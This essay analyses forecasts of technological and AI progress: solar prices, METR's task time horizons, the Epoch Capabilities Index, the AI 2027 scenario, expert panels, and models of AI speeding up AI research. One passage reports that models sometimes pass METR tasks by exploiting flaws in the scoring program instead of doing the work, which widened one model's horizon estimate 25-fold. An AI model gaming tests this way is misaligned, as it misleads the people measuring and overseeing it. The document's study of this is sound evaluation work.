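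Cost per unit is a crude measure of progress. A transistor on a modern chip does not perform like a separate transistor from the 1960s, and a television set today is far better than one from 1950. Electricity is easier to compare, because a kilowatt-hour is always the same amount of energy, but making electricity cleaner and safer has raised its cost. Nagy and colleagues concede that no single number can describe a technology's performance. They argue that a poor measure should make forecasting harder, so it is surprising that trends are visible at all.

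These tests are good evidence for the trends, but they do not show what people will be able to do with the technology, which Kurzweil predicted much less well than computing power. A forecaster who wants a date for machine intelligence still needs a threshold, and the tests do not help choose one.

### How the solar forecast turned out

Farmer and Lafond used all their solar data up to 2013 to forecast the price of panels until 2030. Their central forecast was that the price would keep falling by about 10% a year. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

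Farmer and Lafond's central forecast was that the inflation-adjusted price of solar panels would fall to a third of its 2013 level by 2024. It fell further, so progress was somewhat faster than they expected. This supports the method, but one forecast can't show whether its probabilities are right. They also chose solar panels as their example when the technology was already an outstanding success.

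The same paper contains a solar forecast that has done much worse. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar energy could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027 if its use kept growing at the same rate. This will almost certainly not happen, because solar supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy use. They had presented the forecast as a simple extrapolation without error estimates, and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path. But the International Energy Agency's optimistic scenario, in which solar panels supply 16% of electricity in 2050, now looks too cautious.

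A price can keep halving for a long time, but a technology's share of the world's energy cannot exceed 100%. To increase that share, people must also build power lines and storage and replace equipment that runs on other fuels. The price of solar panels can fall as predicted while this work takes longer.

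## METR's measurements of task length: extrapolating AI progress since 2025

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI systems can do, which forecasters can't infer from the cost of computing power. It estimates the length of the tasks a system can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and extended the trend to tasks that take a person a month. METR has kept testing new models since then, so the extrapolation can be scored against the results.

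### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, for example, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The last seven are research problems in machine learning that take an expert about eight hours each.

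METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, recording more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded.

AI models then attempted the same tasks, using software that let them run programs and edit files, and an automatic scorer marked the results. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. If t is the length of a task, the probability that the model completes it is

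p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The exponent b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of their 50% horizons, which makes b about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would then complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

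Elo chess ratings use the same curve. The logarithm of the task's length replaces the opponent's rating, and the model "wins" if it completes the task.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks new results, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model works for two hours.

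### The forecast of March 2025

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, reached about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of about a dozen leading models' horizons and estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

They extended the line to tasks of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long, so a model with this horizon might be able to learn its way around a job. METR later revised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon to 60 minutes. From there, the threshold formula gives

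T = 207 · log2(167) ≈ 1,530 days,

or a little over four years from the model's release in February 2025. The central estimate in the paper was also mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kwa and colleagues warned that this interval left out their two largest sources of uncertainty, which were that the trend might change and that the tasks might not represent real work.

METR was less worried about the absolute level of its measurements. If every measured task horizon were ten times too long, the forecast date would slip by about 3.3 doublings (log2(10)), or less than two years.

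METR also noticed that growth seemed faster from 2024 onwards. If that rate continued, AI could complete month-long tasks as soon as early 2027. METR had little confidence in this forecast because it used data from only seven models.

### How the forecast did by February 2026

The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's revised horizon and compares the 207-day trend with later measurements. The last column shows how much later the trend would have reached each measured horizon.

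| Model | Release | Horizon on the 207-day trend | Measured horizon | Ahead of the trend by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (start) | 60 minutes | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 71 minutes | 121 minutes | 5 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 104 minutes | 214 minutes | 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 minutes | 320 minutes | 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | about 12 hours | 13 months |

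*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.6, but the doubling time in its title was already out of date. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 97 days, more than twice as fast as the forecast.

METR changed its measurements during the year, which makes the comparison less exact. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite of 228 tasks (METR, 2026). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a task was confusing or easy to cheat on. On the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose only from 56 to 60. On the old suite, GPT-5 was only about three and a half months ahead of the trend.

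The forecast still looked good in November 2025, when METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the old suite and described the improvement as on trend. A doubling every 207 days would have given about 2 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.5 came out within days and scored 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite.

METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Only the last measurement in the table postdates the correction. But a 20% error is only about a third of a doubling, or about two months on the 207-day trend.

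The measurements are a larger source of uncertainty. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Even 170 minutes is above the 150 the trend predicted, so the models were probably ahead of the forecast. But the 13-month figure could easily be off by several months either way.

Kwa and colleagues were right that growth would stay roughly exponential but wrong about the rate, as Cotra was about algorithms. If Farmer and Lafond's error formula applies to time horizons, six years of data should have been enough to estimate the rate accurately for a forecast one year ahead, so their mistake suggests that the growth rate had changed.

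Researchers made a similar mistake when forecasting a different time horizon, which covers questions that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably already has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

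### Which years to fit

METR's January 2026 data give three doubling times, depending on the first year included. The last column of this table starts from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth over two years | Horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold | February 2027 |

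Under the fastest trend, the horizon grows 23 times as much in two years as under the slowest, but it reaches month-long tasks only about 17 months sooner.

A short window has few models in it, so one or two unusual ones can change the slope of the trend. A long window averages over years when companies built and trained models differently. Forecasters can also fool themselves by choosing a window after seeing which one fits, but Kwa and colleagues had already published the faster alternative in March 2025. For models to complete month-long tasks by early 2027, the time horizon would have to double about every 100 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level, which is close to what happened over the next year. The longer record, which Kwa and colleagues had good statistical reasons to prefer, gave the worse forecast.

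The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89, mostly because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while those for newer models rose. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the suite now measures a slightly different trend.

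A task that takes a person twice as long may not be much harder for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

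The leading models passed through the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which may explain some of the fast growth measured from those years onward. It can't explain the rise in horizons from one hour to twelve between February 2025 and February 2026, because all of that growth was above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each model's underlying ability and adjusted the scale, they got almost the same chart as METR's.

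In its 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But that data ended in March 2025, before most of the faster growth, and a hyperbola would produce a shrinking doubling time. METR rejects a logistic trend because growth shows no sign of slowing, but there could still be a ceiling far above the current level, as with the trends Modis studied.

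### Running out of long tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. The January 2026 suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates. By February, METR (2026) described the suite as "now nearly saturated".

A model that completes most of the longest tasks has a horizon beyond the range of the data, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are 30 tasks that take 16 hours each. If a model completes 18 of them, its horizon is about 26 hours, with b at 0.86. If it completes 21, its horizon is about 43 hours.

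METR reached this limit in May 2026, when it estimated the task length for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". It added a warning to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating made the problem worse. A model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, so METR flags suspicious attempts and has people review them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR's estimates ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. That is a 25-fold range, or more than four and a half doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the difference between the two estimates equals about a year and a half of progress.

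Leaving out the unreliable values can distort the trend too. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule and refits its data without any model whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. This cutoff keeps a new model that scores 15 hours but drops one that scores 17, which tends to make recent growth look slower than it was.

METR returned to the question in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

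If a working week is 40 hours, the 207-day trend would have reached week-long tasks in about March 2028, so Astra did so about 18 months ahead of the trend. Two more doublings at the new rate would bring month-long tasks in about April 2027, over a year before the start of the interval in the 2025 paper. But the updated suite includes much longer tasks whose lengths are estimates, so the one-week figure depends more on people's guesses about how long work takes than the one-hour figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

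Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with task length beyond the present range. If difficulty levels off again over some range of lengths, time horizons could jump from a week to several months with little real improvement in the models. If it starts rising faster, horizons could appear to stall while models keep getting better.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

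Epoch AI, the research group whose data corrected Cotra's forecast, combines the results of many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like METR, Epoch uses a statistical model to estimate how difficult the tests are and how able each AI is, but it doesn't tie the result to human working time. Epoch can therefore include many kinds of test and add harder ones when models master the old ones, but a point on the index has no plain meaning.

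The highest score was about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the highest score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In its data up to September 2026, the highest score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. On this measure, progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been steady since.

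The index therefore supports the forecasters who gave more weight to METR's data since 2024. It also gives less reason to expect METR's doubling time to keep shrinking. In METR's model, the horizon grows exponentially when ability rises steadily, so a constant yearly gain in index points is consistent with a constant doubling time. This holds only if Epoch's scale measures ability in the same way as METR's model, and is subject to Walsh's objection that growth in intelligence depends on the choice of scale.

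Public scores also leave out models that companies haven't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that this data included test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three unreleased models that were better than anything the public had seen. From about October 2025, the scores rose about twice as steeply as before. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's progress is now about twice as fast as it was a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

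The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models' scores rule out the possibility that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate of progress had not changed. Someone who saw only the public scores could reasonably reach that conclusion.

Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. On its internal version of the index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about a sixth faster than Epoch's figure of 14, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The public index has been steady, but it would be slow to show an acceleration that began inside one company.

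### Reliability

A worker who fails half the time is not much use for many jobs, so critics object to METR's choice of 50%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points to the large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. It proposes that a model may have a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

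p(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Under this formula, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon. A model that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

A factor of 69 is about six doublings, which would take three and a half years at 207 days per doubling, or a year and a half at 89. METR replies that the trends for the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, so it expects higher levels of reliability to follow the same trend. This is plausible but untested. METR doesn't measure the 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

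The half-life formula also treats failures as accidents that could happen on any task, but models succeed or fail at a given task more consistently than this implies. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when models attempted a task repeatedly, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Someone who knows which tasks a model can do may therefore get much better reliability than its 50% horizon suggests.

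### Realism

METR's tasks are self-contained and have results that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people, unstated background knowledge and goals that a program can't score. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems.

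Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. The researchers also tested models on real problems from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these problems as the code's maintainers, and the models' results were in line with the contractors' times. A model's horizon would therefore be 5 to 18 times shorter if measured against the maintainers' times, which would delay reaching any threshold by 16 to 28 months if horizons double every 207 days.

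METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. It expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differ in length. If horizons on real work are shorter than those on test tasks by a constant factor, AI will reach a given horizon on real work later, but the doubling time will be the same.

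The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI that the gap is large and growing. He finds that the horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

OpenAI's own figures support him on the size of the gap. In March 2026 its AI agents completed 23% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 13% of those that take four to eight. By the autumn they completed 46% and 35%. A logistic curve through each pair of figures puts the 50% horizon at roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in the autumn, far shorter than the working week that METR's tests gave for Astra. But these estimates imply that the horizon doubled about every five months, which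 is slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than the seven months in the original forecast.

These figures are rough, and staff choose which tasks to give the agents. If they handed over harder work as the models improved, the real progress was faster than the success rates show. The results also varied widely with the type of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring the training of models, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Faisal reports a similar weakness in METR's November update, where the models still fell short of people on work that requires judgment and has no answer a program can check.

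If the horizon for OpenAI's real research tasks kept doubling every five months, it would reach one month around mid-2029. Kwa and colleagues had given the same date for their much tidier test tasks.

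## AI 2027 and the expert panels: forecasting when AI speeds up AI research

People did most of the research behind the trends in computing power, algorithms and task length. If AI systems take over AI research, the process that produced those trends will change, and nobody has data from after the change. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next one.

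Forecasters disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive. In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI far more capable than people arrives around the end of 2027. A year later, the median expert on a large panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

### Whether doublings speed up or slow down

Suppose AI can do every task in AI software research, and the stock of computer chips stays the same. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of the software's power takes more work than the last.

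Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare these two effects in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. This is not the r in Good's loop, which counted the further improvements that each improvement leads to, although the critical value is 1 in both cases. Write S for the power of the software, Q for the total research effort so far and c for a constant. Then

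S = c · Q^r.

Doubling S means multiplying Q by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 32-fold gain in ten months, then ever slower |
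| 1 | The same as the last | About 4,000-fold gain in a year |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter than the last | Infinite after 5.6 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter than the last | Infinite after 2.7 months |

When r is above 1, the formula gives hyperbolic growth, as in the doomsday equation. Physical limits must eventually slow progress, so Eth and Davidson don't expect anything to become infinite. But they see no good reason why those limits should lie just above human ability.

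Progress could be fast even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson compare the 30-fold gain in the first row with the current yearly growth from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. Freezing the chip supply would therefore not immediately stop AI from improving.

Forecasters can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Epoch AI's median estimate for image-recognition programs was 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Each doubling would take 19% longer than the last at 0.8 and 33% less time at 2.4, so progress could either slow down or speed up within that range. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

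Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4. They went above Epoch's figure for image recognition because that figure leaves out new abilities and improvements that engineers make after the main training run. They thought each of these could as much as double r, but nobody has measured either effect well. The estimates also come from years when researchers kept getting more chips. With a fixed supply, a larger AI workforce would have more ideas but could not run more experiments to test them, unless each experiment needed less computing power.

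With r at 3, the fifth doubling would take less than five days, but training a leading model can take months. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Eth and Davidson reply that engineers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining ten-fold gain to make it larger.

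Even if each run is shorter than the last, the software may go through only finitely many generations by any given date. If the nth run takes 2/n months, for example, the first four runs take 2 months, 1 month, two-thirds of a month and half a month. The runs shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit.

### How *AI 2027* arrived at its dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* as a month-by-month story with supporting forecasts. Scott Alexander wrote the prose. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but he thought working out specific possibilities was valuable, even if they were unlikely. The story's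 dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, but his median had moved to 2028 by the time it came out.

To get the dates, the team first extended the trend in METR's time horizons to the level at which AI could do all the programming at a leading AI company, which happens in March 2027 in the story. The team then estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each later milestone without AI's help, and divided this by how much AI would speed up the research. If people would need four years to reach a milestone, a fivefold speedup would shorten that to about ten months, and a 25-fold speedup to about two months.

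Lifland put a 45% chance on time horizons growing faster than exponentially even before AI sped up the research. In that case, each doubling in the model took 10% less time than the one before. He reasoned that doublings might get easier as tasks get longer, since someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. An AI that could handle tasks of any length would also have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

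The assumption has a very large effect. The table shows how long it takes to reach a given horizon if the first doubling takes four months.

| Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 35 months |
| 40 | 160 months | 39 months |
| Infinitely many | Never | 40 months |

In June 2025 the blogger titotal challenged the forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, describes much of the critique as an attack on the unjustified shape of the faster-than-exponential curve. The response's author had already found the curve suspicious and had set its probability to about zero when experimenting with the team's code.

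The table supports titotal's objection. If a forecaster thinks 10 doublings are needed but the true number is 20, their estimate of the required horizon is too low by a factor of about 1,000. This mistake moves the date by 40 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only nine months if each doubling is shorter than the last. With shrinking doubling times, the result therefore depends mostly on the assumed rate of shrinkage and much less on what METR measured.

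Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that titotal had found some mistakes, and they paid a $500 bounty for them. But they didn't think the critique overturned their main conclusion, that AI able to replace the best programmers was a serious possibility by 2027. Lifland argued that publishing even a flawed model lets other people see the reasoning and improve on it. He had released a revised model shortly before the critique came out, but titotal thought it addressed only a minority of the objections.

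*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model has to match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places. A model can be useful without reproducing every past measurement, but an assumption that largely determines the answer needs better support than a general argument that doublings should get easier.

METR's later results don't yet show the doublings getting shorter. Each doubling took about 3.3 months between February 2025 and February 2026, and about four months from then until GPT-6 Astra in September. If each had taken 10% less time than the last, the later ones would have averaged about two and a half months. This evidence is weak, because the later doublings would have been that fast if Astra's true horizon were just twice METR's estimate.

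### Revised dates and a grade for 2025

The AI Futures Project later built a new model. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his date by a similar amount. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

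One reason the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists for its new date is that the AI Futures Project had switched to METR's revised tasks, which gave recent models longer time horizons. Part of the change in date therefore came from better measurement rather than faster progress. In its next update, the project reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them.

Kokotajlo's dates have moved from 2027 to 2028, then to late 2029, then back to mid-2028, although the milestone also changed a little. A forecaster who revises his dates in both directions is at least responding to new evidence, but a median that shifts by more than a year in three months is not very precise.

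The team also graded the story's predictions for 2025 and judged that real progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace. It later said the figure was "more like 75%". In the story, AI can do all the programming 23 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, this would take 35 months, until about March 2028. At 75%, it would take 31 months, until about November 2027.

Both dates assume that the ratio stays the same. In the story, progress speeds up sharply once AI does most of the research. If that doesn't happen, the real world will fall much further behind. No one could have foreseen this from the good grade for 2025, because that year's predictions mainly tested the part of the story in which people still did the research.

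### What the expert panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year survey of AI experts, the public, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the survey asked when AGI would arrive. Its definition of AGI was demanding, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

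The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the year this happens was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so their median date without that assumption would be later than 2050.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders, but the median expert still gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040.

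A question's wording can also distort a survey. Panelists had to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best description of progress by 2030. The first version of the report treated these shares as probabilities. But if everyone thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and everyone will recognise it if it happens, the share choosing it will be either 0% or 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report after critics pointed this out, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question also depends on what panelists will later agree on, so its dates include any delay in reaching agreement.

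Models met some of the panel's short-range forecasts early. The institute concluded in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. Kurzweil predicted computing power much better than he predicted how people would use it. Experts could similarly underestimate test scores and still be right that AI will take decades to master every office job.

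Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, asks about two easier milestones. "Weakly general" AI has to pass tests that include an exam and an old video game. The "first general AI system" also has to assemble a model car. The table gives the Metaculus medians as of July 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | A company would rather lay off its programmers than give up AI | Mid-2028 |
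| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, even though they come from a similar crowd with the same information. The panel's definition of AGI is stricter than Kokotajlo's milestone by an even wider margin, because a company could find AI indispensable for programming long before AI outperformed the best lawyers and architects.

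Data can matter just as much. Crox's newer growth rates alone moved the median of Davidson's model 13 years earlier. Feedback assumptions can have the largest effect, because r just above 1 produces an explosion and r just below 1 produces a slowdown. These effects can't simply be added up to explain the 22-year gap between Kokotajlo's forecast and the experts', because panelists don't enter each assumption separately.

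Past predictions give little reason to trust experts' dates. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' predictions looked much like both non-experts' predictions and earlier ones that had already failed. Unlike Kokotajlo's date, the experts' date of 2050 falls in the same range, at 24 years away. It could still be right, but agreement among experts is weak evidence for it.

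### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. According to METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), some mean any feedback from AI to its own development, others mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others mean development that no longer needs people. A company and a critic can therefore disagree about whether it has begun and both be right by their own definitions.

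Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already speeding up the company's AI research but can't yet design its own successor without people. Anthropic later published an index of how much of this research its model Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. These figures warrant caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

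These findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the true gain could be larger. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier fits this. But an AI company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people, so faster progress alone doesn't show how strong the feedback is.

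Sceptics accept that AI helps with programming but doubt that this will lead to runaway progress. Gary Marcus argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control, and that AGI will require new ideas. Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks in September 2026 as flat. That looks too pessimistic for the full year, given how much the success rates rose after March. But much of the rise may have come before the summer, and better results on such tasks don't prove that research as a whole has sped up.

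Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition is

r · e · k > 1.

Here r is the return to research, much as Eth and Davidson define it. The research gain e is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last term, k, is the number of index points that AI gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

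Algorithms and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1. Epoch's data gave a k of about 6.5. For the acceleration to continue, each extra index point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

They estimated the actual gain from the progress between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is

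ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9% a point, which is well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the real gain even further below the threshold.

However, the conclusion depends heavily on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate they cite suggests, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% a point, below the 9% figure. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. METR describes the calibration as "very loose" and says the two METR researchers who worked on the paper can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

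The gain per point is also probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So an average over the past year or so could be below the threshold even if the latest models are already close to it.

Feedback strong enough to start an acceleration may not last. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that process 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls only from 2 units to 1.01, so efficiency doesn't quite double. Progress would surge and then stall until somebody improved the other process. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts similar friction throughout AI research, with more duplicated work as companies add agents. It predicts that, in hindsight, progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

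AI might also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. A program can quickly test whether new code runs faster, but judging a business plan takes longer. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to easily checked tasks is more likely in the near term than a general one. In that case, the AI Futures Project could be right about programming while the panel is right about most other occupations.

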